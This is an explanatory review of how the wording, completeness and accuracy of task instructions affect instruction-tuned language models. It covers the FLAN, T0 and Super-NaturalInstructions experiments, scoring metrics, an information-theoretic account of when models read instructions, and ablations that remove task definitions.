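# How the Wording and Accuracy of Task Instructions Affect What Instruction-Tuned Language Models Learn

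## Instruction tuning, held-out tasks and what makes an instruction good

Instruction tuning is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model continues text fluently, but it may continue a request instead of answering it. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on many tasks, each written as an instruction, an input and the response a user would want. The aim is a model that can do a new task from a written instruction. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the prompt contains the instruction and the input but no solved examples.

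Some instructions in the training collections define a task in a paragraph, others hint at it in about six words, and some contain mistakes. Researchers have tested whether better instructions produce a model that follows instructions better by removing, rewording, correcting or damaging the instructions. Their results appear to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments changed different properties of the instructions, at different stages, and scored the answers differently.

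### How the training works

For instruction tuning, a developer starts with a pretrained model and a collection of tasks, usually converted from datasets that researchers built for other purposes. Each task has a set of instances, each consisting of an input and its correct output. The developer combines an instruction with each input into one text, then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct output more probable after that text.

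Two common ways to combine an instruction with an example are to put a definition of the task before the input and to use a template, which is an instruction with blanks for the parts of the example. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) gives the template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the possible responses.

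For one example, the quantity that training makes smaller (the loss) is

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}, \text{input})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. If the model gives the correct response a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at a probability of 0.9 it falls to 0.11. A response usually has several tokens, so Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, write the loss over a whole dataset as a sum:

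$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(t_{ij} \mid s_i, t_{i,<j})$$

Here s_i is the instruction and input of example i, and t_ij is the j-th token of its response. The sum runs over response tokens only, so the model conditions on the instruction but isn't trained to predict it. No term in the loss measures whether the response fits the instruction. If an instruction asks for a summary and the response in the data is "yes", training raises the probability of "yes" after that instruction, just as it would for a sensible pair.

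### FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct

Many of the experiments on instruction wording come from three projects from 2021 and 2022. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built FLAN at Google. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. Each training example used one of its dataset's templates, chosen at random. The pretrained model had 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 in zero-shot use on 20 of 25 datasets.

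T0 also used 62 datasets in 12 tasks, but Sanh and colleagues collected its templates through an open call. Thirty-six contributors at 24 institutions wrote them with PromptSource, a tool built for the purpose. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when the researchers described it, or 11.7 per dataset. The researchers encouraged contributors to be varied and creative because they wanted a model that could handle different wordings. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model built on Google's pretrained T5, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

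Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used more tasks and longer instructions in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, contributed by 88 people. Each task has one definition, meant to specify completely how an input maps to an output, and a few correct and incorrect examples. The model they trained on it, Tk-Instruct, also builds on T5. Results kept improving as they added tasks, but using more than 64 instances per task gave little further improvement.

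The table compares the three as training sets. The task and instruction counts for FLAN and T0 come from *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023). The lengths come from Wang and colleagues, who measured PromptSource for the T0 column. Kung and Peng count 24 test tasks for FLAN, one fewer than the 25 datasets on which Wei and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.

| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
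|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the largest model | 137 billion | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Training tasks (English) | 38 | 39 | 757 |
| Instructions in training | 380 | about 390 | 757 |
| Average length of an instruction, in words | 8.2 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
| Test tasks (English) | 24 | 11 | 119 |

These differences affect how much harm a bad instruction can do. In P3, a faulty template is one of about a dozen for its dataset, and the model is also trained on the same kind of example with the others. In Super-NaturalInstructions, a faulty definition accompanies every instance of its task, but that task is one of 757.

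### Holding out whole types of task

All three projects measured success on held-out tasks, which they kept out of training. Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021) explains that training on one question-answering dataset might help with another, so leaving out only the test dataset could overstate what the model can do with an unfamiliar task. Wei and colleagues therefore left out the entire cluster of similar datasets, which meant training a separate model for each cluster they tested. When they tested entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), they also left out the paraphrase datasets, because the two kinds of task are so similar.

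Sanh and colleagues trained one main model and held out four types of task from its training: entailment, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and identifying which sense of a word a text uses. Wang and colleagues held out 12 categories of task and also removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. Wei and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues both acknowledge that the boundaries between task types are partly a matter of judgement.

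Iyer and colleagues tested models on three kinds of held-out data: tasks from new categories, new tasks from familiar categories, and new instances of familiar tasks. A result for one kind may not hold for another. A model can often recognise a task it was trained on from the input, but for a task from a new category it has much less information besides the instruction.

### How instruction data have changed since

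FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions are now mostly of historical interest as training sets, although the experiments still depend on them. Current training data are largely open-ended requests with responses written by other models. Wang (2025), in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, traces this shift from human-written task definitions to Self-Instruct, a method in which a model generates its own instructions and training examples. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations, while modern systems often use millions of examples. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used 2,152,112 prompts to fine-tune the Instruct version of their open model. Of these, 89,981 (about 4 per cent) came from FLAN and 302,406 from WildChat, a collection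 of real conversations with chatbots. The next stage was preference learning on about 260,000 prompts, in which the model trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better. For many pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response from a large model and the worse one from a small model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, a fixed rule checks the answer instead of a learned reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) uses the same order of stages. Kung and Peng point out that newer models have no clear boundaries between tasks and are tested on new instructions, whereas FLAN and T0 were tested on new tasks. Findings about task definitions therefore do not automatically apply to newer models.

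### Three ways of scoring an answer

Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. It suits classification, where only a small set of answers is allowed (the label space), such as "yes" and "no". If the reference is "0" and the model produces "no", the answer counts as wrong, even if the judgement behind it was right.

Rouge-L gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, precision P is L divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall R is L divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score is 2PR/(P+R), multiplied by 100. For example, if the reference is "detailed observation of stars" and the answer is "observation of the stars", the longest shared sequence is "observation of stars", so P and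 R are both 3/4 and the score is 75.

Wang and colleagues used Rouge-L across all their tasks. They found that it ranked models almost exactly as human judges did, with a correlation of 0.998 over several methods. But the metric can fail badly on particular tasks. In grammar correction, a model that copies the faulty sentence unchanged gets a high score because most of the words were already right.

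In rank classification, the evaluator computes the probability the model gives each permitted answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't generate any text. Sanh and colleagues scored T0 this way on multiple-choice tasks. Wei and colleagues noted that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", leaving too little for the word "yes" itself, so for FLAN they added a list of the permitted answers to the end of each classification prompt.

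The choice of metric can greatly affect how useful an instruction appears. Exact match tests whether the model knows which labels are allowed as well as whether it can do the task, so an instruction that lists the labels can raise the score without making the model better at the task. The same instruction may make little difference under rank classification, which already limits the model to the allowed labels.

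Much of T0's apparent weakness on the classification tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions was a failure to produce the expected labels. Wang and colleagues reported that T0 scored 32.3 Rouge-L on the benchmark's English test tasks, against 62.0 for Tk-Instruct. They suspected that T0 did badly because its training prompts looked so different from their task definitions. Kung and Peng then found that only about 65 per cent of T0's answers to the classification tasks were permitted labels. When they restricted its output to those labels, its exact match rose from 34.03 to 51.31, higher than the 47.12 of a small Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction.

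### What "quality" covers

Wang and colleagues asked reviewers to check that each instruction was "clear and sufficient for an average language speaker" to do the task, and also grammatical, fluent and concise. The main rule for P3 was looser: a template had to be grammatical, and a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task had to be able to understand it. These standards combine several properties that an experimenter can change separately:

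- Accuracy: whether the instruction describes the response that goes with it.
- Completeness: whether it gives everything needed to produce that response, including the label space.
- Clarity: whether a competent reader can tell what to do.
- Consistency of format: whether the instructions in a collection present their tasks in the same way.
- Freedom from surface errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation.

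An entailment task from Super-NaturalInstructions illustrates the differences. The model must say whether one sentence entails another, answering "1" for yes and "0" for no. In one example, the first sentence is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet", the second is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq", and the correct answer is "0". The table gives four possible instructions for this task, and the first is a shortened form of the real definition.

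| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Decide whether the first sentence entails the second. Answer 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. |
| Incomplete | Decide whether the first sentence entails the second. |
| Wrong | Decide whether the two sentences are about the same subject. Answer 1 if they are and 0 if they are not. |
| Scrambled | second it 0 whether the does Answer entails if first not 1 the and Decide does sentence if it |

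The incomplete version is accurate but omits the label space, so a person could follow it perfectly, answer "no", and score nothing under exact match. The wrong version gives the right label space but describes the wrong task. Both sentences are about weapons in Iraq, so anyone who followed it would answer "1", while the response in the data is still "0". Another way to make the instruction wrong would be to keep the entailment question and swap the two labels.

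The scrambled version contains every word of the accurate one, including both labels and the word "entails", and makes no false claim. But it has lost the word order that tied each label to its meaning, so it is unclear and, in practice, incomplete. A misspelled version ("Decied wether the frist sentence...") would still tell most readers exactly what to do, so a study of typing errors should not be treated as evidence about wrong instructions.

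An irrelevant instruction differs from a wrong one in that it gives no information about the task, true or false. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), also on entailment, Webson and Pavlick wrote separate sets of instructive, irrelevant and misleading templates, and graded the misleading ones by how far they strayed from the real task.

Consistency of format can only be judged across a collection of instructions. Iyer and colleagues show how four collections would present the same question, which asks which of two events is the more plausible effect of a third. In Super-NaturalInstructions, the correct response is "1". In FLAN, PromptSource and the older CrossFit, it is the full text of the chosen sentence, though CrossFit includes no instruction. A model trained on all four has to work out from the prompt which form to use. P3's creators wanted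 such variety, so it is debatable whether it is a fault.

Task instructions can contain errors even after careful review. Each contribution to Super-NaturalInstructions went through an automatic check and several rounds of comments from other contributors, and crowdworkers then reviewed the English tasks. The definition of one test task still begins "In this task your given two statements," though the error is harmless to a human reader.

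### Where the instruction changes

An experimenter can alter the instruction in training, at test time, or both, and each design tests something different. Wang and colleagues ran all three with a 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct. They replaced the task definition with a short code made from the dataset's name and the task category, and measured performance by Rouge-L on held-out tasks.

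| | Tested with definitions | Tested with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with definitions | 45.0 | 17.3 |
| Trained with codes | 33.3 | 21.2 |

Replacing the definition only at test time lowered performance by 27.7 points. This drop measures how much a trained model depends on the instruction it is given, but is a poor measure of what the definitions contributed during training. Replacing the definition only in training lowered performance by 11.7 points, which is a better measure of what the model learned from definitions. Wei and colleagues used the same design when they trained a version of FLAN without instructions and tested it with them. But in this design definitions first appear at test time, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar format.

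Replacing the definition in both training and testing lowered performance by 23.8 points. The formats now match, but the model has less information about the new task when it answers, so performance could drop even if the definitions had taught it nothing in training. The absence of a drop is more informative, because it means the model did as well without the missing text at either stage, at least on those tasks and by that metric.

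## Theory: when a model has a reason to read the instruction

During instruction tuning, the loss falls whenever the model gives the correct response a higher probability, whichever part of the prompt it used. If the input alone is enough to predict the response, a model that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that follows it. Training therefore rewards attention to the instruction only where the input does not already show what the task is.

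### How much an instruction adds

Conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory, expresses this idea exactly. With X for the input, Z for the instruction and Y for the response, it is

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid Z,X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid Z,X)}{p(Y\mid X)}\right]$$

H stands for entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the response given only the input, and the second is the uncertainty given both the input and the instruction. Their difference is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the response. The two entropies are also the lowest average losses a model can reach without the instruction and with it, so their difference is how much ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable training loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

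Suppose a training set of film reviews pairs each review equally often with two instructions, "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?" For a favourable review, the answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per answer, while a model that reads it can bring the loss to zero.

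If film reviews occur only with "Is this review positive?" and news articles only with "Is this article about sport?", a model can infer the question from the kind of text. Ignoring the instruction then doesn't increase its loss, even though both instructions are accurate, complete and clear. Real collections fall somewhere in between. If one input in ten occurred with two such tasks and the rest with only one, ignoring the instruction would raise the average loss by about 0.07 nats.

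Errors in the instructions also reduce the information they provide. Suppose someone picks 10 per cent of the examples in the first training set at random and swaps their instructions. A model then minimises its loss by giving a probability of 0.9 to the answer the instruction calls for. That loss is about 0.325 nats, so the instruction provides 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats of information.

| Instructions swapped | Information in the instruction (nats) | Ideal probability of the answer the instruction calls for |
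|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.69 | 0 |

When 10 per cent of the instructions are wrong, nearly half the information is lost, but the ideal model's most probable answer is still right for every accurate instruction. Exact match on a clean test set would not fall until half the instructions were wrong, so it could miss substantial damage to the training data.

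The last row shows that mutual information measures association, whether or not the instructions are true. If every instruction is swapped, the instructions still predict the answers perfectly, and a model can reach zero loss by learning that "positive" means "negative". Such a model would fail when a user gave it an accurate instruction.

A paraphrase of an instruction adds information only if it changes the expected response, for example by asking for "true" or "false" in place of "yes" or "no". Ten paraphrases of one question make the instruction harder to guess from the input, but if they all call for the same answer, a model can ignore them and still answer correctly.

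### When the input gives the task away

Researchers in meta-learning described this problem before instruction tuning became common. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples, which serve the same purpose as instructions do here. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* that a model may ignore the examples if it can infer the task from the input. They call this complete memorisation and define it as zero mutual information between the model's prediction and the task's examples, given the input and the learned weights.

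In one case from Yin and colleagues, a model must estimate how far an object has turned from its reference position. With few training objects, the model can recognise each one and memorise its reference position. It then does well in training without learning to use the examples, which it would need to find the reference position of a new object. For image classification, the usual remedy is to assign the label numbers at random for each task, so that no single model can solve every task without using the examples. This remedy does not work everywhere. Yin and colleagues point out that a system for suggesting medication cannot train on random pairings of symptoms and prescriptions.

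Robotics provides a more direct test with instructions. A robot's training data often pair a scene with only one kind of task. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, a 2025 paper on robot policies, gives the example of a visible drawer, which makes an instruction to open or close it likely. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on camera images without instructions and compared it with a model that had them. They used LIBERO, a four-part benchmark of simulated tasks.

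| Part of LIBERO | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three parts, each scene has one task. In Goal, the same scene can call for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the model without instructions almost always failed there. The theory predicts this pattern. Lian and colleagues also give a general upper limit on how much information the instruction can add about the action, which is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known.

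Their experiment shows where instructions were unnecessary, but a model trained with instructions might still use them there. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that removing the prompt from π0.5, a robot-control model already trained with instructions, cut its success rate from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on Object and from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on Goal. The larger fall on Goal fits the theory, but the fall on Object shows that a model can come to depend on a prompt it could have done without. Part of the fall on Object may also come from the model's unfamiliarity with an empty prompt. A model can also depend on a prompt without following its meaning. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

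A small advantage in training loss can also accompany a large difference in success under new conditions. On two large sets of real robot recordings, Lian and colleagues' model without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. In a simulator that looked different from the training scenes, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while their baseline with instructions succeeded in 55.2 per cent of trials. Mutual information in the training data describes what training rewards but does not predict how much a model will need the instruction elsewhere.

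In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested robot models on familiar scenes with instructions that named a different object than in training. Two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded. They also failed every time the researchers kept the instruction and moved the objects, so ignoring the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

The same reasoning applies to text, though less neatly. The format of an entailment example may reveal the task but not whether the answer should be "1" or "yes", so a definition that gives the labels still adds information. For a training task, the model may learn to recognise the dataset and memorise its labels, which could help explain why models trained without task definitions can do well.

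### The Task-Specificity Score

Mutual information is an average over a dataset, and researchers usually don't know the probabilities needed to compute it. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose an estimate for single training examples. It compares how probable the response is under its own instruction with how probable it is under other instructions for the same input:

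$$\mathrm{TSS}=\log\frac{p_\theta(Y\mid Z,X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(Y\mid Z_k,X)}$$

Here Z₁ to Z_K are the alternative instructions, and θ is a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. If the response has a probability of 0.8 under its own instruction and an average of 0.1 under the alternatives, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. If both figures are 0.5, the score is zero, and the response fits the other instructions just as well.

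Kadasi and colleagues generated the alternatives by giving a 12-billion-parameter model the input without the response and asking for four instructions of at most 25 words each. Each instruction had to be answerable from the input alone and call for a different type of output. When an example had no separate input, the model saw the original instruction and wrote others on the same general topic. Much smaller models then computed the probabilities.

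The score measures how well an instruction fits its response, whereas mutual information measures whether the dataset makes the instruction necessary. A summary of a news article is much more probable after "Summarise this article" than after "List the people mentioned", so it would score highly. But if every news article in the training set came with a request for a summary, a model could ignore the instruction without doing any worse. The score would still be high, because it depends on tasks that someone might plausibly request for an input, whether or not the training set contains them.

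Very poor alternatives can also inflate the score, because they make the denominator tiny. Kadasi and colleagues address this with a contrastive variant, TSS++. It uses the alternatives under which the response is most probable, and includes the true instruction in the denominator:

$$\mathrm{TSS{+}{+}}=\log\frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}+\alpha s$$

Here, s is the log-probability of the response under the true instruction, divided by the response's length, and s_j is the same quantity under alternative instruction j. The setting τ controls how sharply the score separates the instructions. The last term, weighted by α, favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability, as a rough measure of quality.

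Kadasi and colleagues used both scores to select or weight training examples from three datasets for three small models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen, each with about a billion parameters or fewer). For each of the nine combinations, they added up the results on four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. When they kept 5 per cent of the data, a version of TSS or TSS++ was best in eight of the nine combinations, but the gain over a random 5 per cent averaged only 0.7 points on totals of roughly 130 to 157. Picking the best of several methods after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate such gains.

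The largest improvement came from Llama on the Alpaca dataset. With a weighted version of TSS++ at the 45 per cent setting, it scored 147.3, compared with 141.2 for random selection and 139.4 for ordinary training on all the data. Across all settings, a TSS variant gave the best result in four of the nine combinations and random selection in three. On 20 task types from Natural Instructions, Llama scored 140.7 when trained on a random 15 per cent of the data and 132.9 when trained on all of it, so some of the apparent benefit of selection comes from training on less data. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can follow an unfamiliar instruction, so the results are weak evidence that selection by TSS improves that ability.

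*What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to each token of a response. Its method, CIG-SFT, compares the token's probability with and without the task input, keeping the earlier response tokens in place. If a token's probability is 0.9 with the task and 0.3 without it, the task reduces the token's surprisal (its negative log-probability) by about 91 per cent. Training gives such tokens more weight. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 38.5 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7 per cent for standard fine-tuning and 36.4 per cent for the best competing method.

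Gu and colleagues treat the whole mathematics problem as the task input, so their result does not separate the instruction from the material it applies to. Their method and TSS both rely on a fixed model's existing probabilities, so an example that teaches an unfamiliar link between instruction and response may get a low score because the model hasn't learned that link yet.

### Regular expressions as instructions

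Synthetic tasks avoid much of this uncertainty because researchers can control what the input reveals. *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) used regular expressions, which are compact patterns for strings of characters, as instructions. The input was a string of up to 15 letters, all "a" or "b", and the model had to answer whether it matched the pattern. The pattern `a*b`, for instance, means any number of a's followed by one b. The string "aab" matches it but does not match `(ab)*`, which means any number of repetitions of "ab". Because the same string can need different answers for different patterns, a model has to use the instruction.

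Finlayson and colleagues trained ByT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that reads text character by character, on 1,000 expressions with 20 strings each. They tested it on 500 new expressions with about 200 strings each. Its accuracy averaged 97.1 per cent, but it reached at least 90 per cent on only 89.6 per cent of the expressions and was perfect on 69.9 per cent.

The researchers then looked for properties that made an expression hard:

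- Many matching strings. The share of expressions on which the model reached 90 per cent accuracy fell from 95.1 per cent to 57.5 per cent when more than 64 short strings matched the pattern.
- Counting in cycles, such as checking whether the number of a's is even. The share was 71.9 per cent for the class of patterns that can require this and 91.9 per cent for the others.
- Many operations. With six operations in the expression, the maximum in the study, the share was 80.3 per cent.
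- A long history to track. Accuracy fell when checking a string meant passing through many distinct states.

Expressions with unfamiliar parts also looked harder at first, but the difference disappeared once the researchers compared expressions with the same number of operations. They used three of the properties (many matches, cyclic patterns and many states) to build a harder dataset, Hard RegSet. After training on Hard RegSet, the model reached 90 per cent accuracy on 65.6 per cent of new hard expressions, compared with 23.4 per cent after training on the original set. The model trained on Hard RegSet reached that accuracy on 11.0 per cent of test expressions from the original set, so practice on difficult instructions had not taught it to handle the more typical ones.

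Finlayson and colleagues suggest that patterns with many matches resemble imprecise instructions. The comparison is doubtful, because every regular expression gives only one correct answer for each string. Their study shows that some accurate and complete instructions are hard to carry out, but it included no vague or wrong instructions for comparison.

The accuracy figures are now out of date, and later synthetic studies used harder tasks and newer models. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced regular expressions with context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures like those in programming languages. OpenAI's o3, the best of the eight models they tested in spring 2025, scored 70.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. All the models fell to near chance on the largest grammars. Petty and colleagues found that the models whose reasoning was visible shifted from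 applying the rules to guessing as strings grew longer. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it used the instruction but could not carry it out, and a benchmark score alone does not show whether this happened or the model ignored the instruction.

Another synthetic study, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), varied the number of instructions. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one piece of text with another. For example, "replace iss with art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small models from scratch on a million examples, changing only the number of different rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule had only a handful of examples.

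Mutual information alone does not explain this threshold. The replacement text appears only in the rule, so the rule is useful however many others there are. With a small set of rules, though, a model can memorise what each one does and treat its text as an arbitrary label. This is enough to predict the training responses but does not help with a new rule. Memorising is harder with a large set, which favours learning what the parts of a rule mean.

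The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. Models trained only on rules with one kind of regular structure, such as repeated letters, failed on less restricted rules, but models trained on a mixture of three structures succeeded. A follow-up, *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), fine-tuned the pretrained model Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules again improved performance on new ones.

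### What pretraining already supplies

The threshold of several hundred rules does not apply to ordinary instruction tuning. FLAN and T0 each drew on only 62 datasets, and both could do new tasks. Unlike the small models in the first string-replacement experiments, they started with extensive knowledge of English, including how answers usually relate to requests. Conditional mutual information in the fine-tuning data does not measure this knowledge.

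In response tuning, researchers fine-tune a model on responses alone, with every instruction removed, so the training data contain no link between instructions and responses. Yet *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) and *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) both report that the resulting models follow instructions, so the link must come from pretraining.

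In the film-review illustration, a pretrained model would already connect "Is this review negative?" with the right answers. If each kind of text came with only one question, fine-tuning would give the model no new reason to read the instruction, but it might not remove the model's existing habit of reading it. A few wrong instructions would also have to work against what the model already knows. How far fine-tuning can override that knowledge has to be tested by experiment, because it cannot be derived from the formula.

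The benefit of a detailed instruction also depends on how reliable the model expects it to be. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) models a task description as prior knowledge with two properties: specificity, meaning how narrowly it identifies the task, and reliability. It measures a description's value as the number of demonstrations that would help equally. For a form of linear regression, the paper shows that a reliable description becomes more valuable as it becomes more specific. If the description may be irrelevant, extra detail adds little unless the prompt also contains demonstrations. Uncertainty about reliability could therefore limit the benefit of a detailed definition in zero-shot use, where there are no demonstrations. In the paper's experiments, pretrained language models underused highly specific descriptions when they answered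 without reasoning, and most came close to the ideal only with reasoning enabled.

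## Experiments that train without the task description

Researchers can test what instructions contribute by training a model without them and measuring how its performance changes. Wei and colleagues did this with FLAN because its improvement on new tasks might have come entirely from practice on many tasks, whatever the prompts contained. They fine-tuned one version on only inputs and outputs, so a translation example was "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." In another version, they put the names of the task and dataset before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

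Wei and colleagues tested the model trained on bare pairs with FLAN's instructions, because nothing else in the prompt would have specified the task. They tested the model trained with names in two ways, with instructions and with names. The translation scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and the others are mostly accuracy.

| Text in training | Text in testing | Entailment | Reading comprehension | Questions without a source text | Translation | Average |
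|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| None | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

Training without instructions lowered the average by 17.9 points, and training with dataset names instead recovered about half of that. An unfamiliar test format cannot explain the whole loss, because the model in the last row was given dataset names in both training and testing and still finished 8.2 points behind FLAN.

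That model beat FLAN on entailment, but Wei and colleagues attribute its high score largely to one dataset, CB, which has only 56 validation examples. The model scored 83.9 on CB, while FLAN averaged 64.1 across templates. If the model had also scored 64.1 on CB, its average over the five entailment datasets would have been 56.2, the same as FLAN's.

Taking out a template removes both the task description and the list of permitted answers that FLAN's classification prompts normally included. The ablation therefore shows that something in the template helped the model, but not which part.

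### Definitions reduced to a list of labels

In May 2023, Kung and Peng trained a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct on Super-NaturalInstructions with three versions of the task definitions: the original, a simplified version that kept only the possible labels, and an empty one. In one task, the original definition tells the model to answer "Yes" if a sentence explicitly answers a given question and "No" otherwise. The simplified version is "Label: Yes. Label: No." Each model was tested with the same type of definition it was trained on.

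Some tasks have answers built from a small vocabulary. For example, one navigation task turns a command into a sequence of moves, and Kung and Peng kept the names of the six possible actions in its simplified definition. Tasks with free-text answers have no labels to keep, so their simplified definitions are blank.

The simplified definitions worked almost as well as the originals at every amount of training data, from 10 to 800 instances per task. This held for exact match on classification tasks and for Rouge-L on the other tasks, most of which ask for free text. In Kung and Peng's tests, the untuned T5 model scored only 12.5 on exact match and 17.6 on Rouge-L. They concluded that definitions help, but only by supplying the label space. A 3-billion-parameter T0 gave a similar result, scoring 60.69 overall with simplified prompts and 61.93 with the full ones.

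The original definitions kept a slight lead when Kung and Peng scored classification by Rouge-L instead of exact match. They traced the lead to tasks such as one that asks what a number in a text refers to. In 94 per cent of that task's test examples, the correct answer is "REFERENCE" followed by words from the text, and neither model ever got such an answer completely right. The model with original definitions predicted "REFERENCE" 55 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the other, and scored 33.8 points higher on Rouge-L. Kung and Peng suspect that it favoured the word because the definition repeats it eight times.

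A second experiment kept the definitions and changed the demonstration in each training prompt, which was correct, missing or "delusive" (in the right format but with a wrong answer). With up to 50 instances per task, wrong demonstrations did almost no harm. At 200 instances, the model trained on correct demonstrations performed slightly better. The effect may have been small partly because the loss covers only the response to the new input, which was still correct, so the model was never trained to produce the wrong answers.

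Wrong demonstrations at test time lowered the scores of all three models, most of all on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". So the models were using the demonstrations in the test prompts, even though the accuracy of the training demonstrations had mattered little.

### How much guessing achieves

To see how much of the gain from instruction tuning could come from knowing the answer format alone, Kung and Peng used a baseline that picks one of the permitted labels at random. It scores 42.65 per cent exact match on the classification test tasks.

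The untuned T5 gave a permitted answer 27 per cent of the time and scored 12.78 per cent exact match. After training on one instance per task, it gave permitted answers 97 per cent of the time and scored 43 per cent, the same as random guessing. With 200 instances per task, exact match rose to 52 per cent, about nine points above guessing.

A model that matches the random baseline may not be guessing, since it could do well on some tasks and worse than chance on others and still average 43. But the average score alone gives no evidence that it has understood the tasks.

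When Kung and Peng restricted T0's answers to the permitted labels, a technique called constrained decoding, its classification score on this benchmark rose from below random guessing to above it, and its Rouge-L over all tasks rose from 32.28 to 40.7. Tk-Instruct gained less than three points on classification from constrained decoding, since 96 per cent of its answers already had the right form. T0 remained far behind Tk-Instruct on the other tasks, where constrained decoding could not help, scoring 27.36 Rouge-L against 42.16.

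### The same test on LLaMA and Alpaca

Kung and Peng later repeated the definition experiment on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and Alpaca. LLaMA is a pretrained model from Meta, and Alpaca is a version of it that Stanford researchers fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions with responses from an OpenAI model.

| Model | Definitions | Classification (exact match) | Other tasks (Rouge-L) |
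|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untuned | Original | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA, trained on the collection | Original | 59.19 | 48.80 |
| LLaMA, trained on the collection | Simplified | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca, no further training | Original | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca, no further training | Simplified | 41.66 | 34.80 |
| Alpaca, trained on the collection | Original | 59.33 | 48.69 |
| Alpaca, trained on the collection | Simplified | 56.17 | 45.69 |

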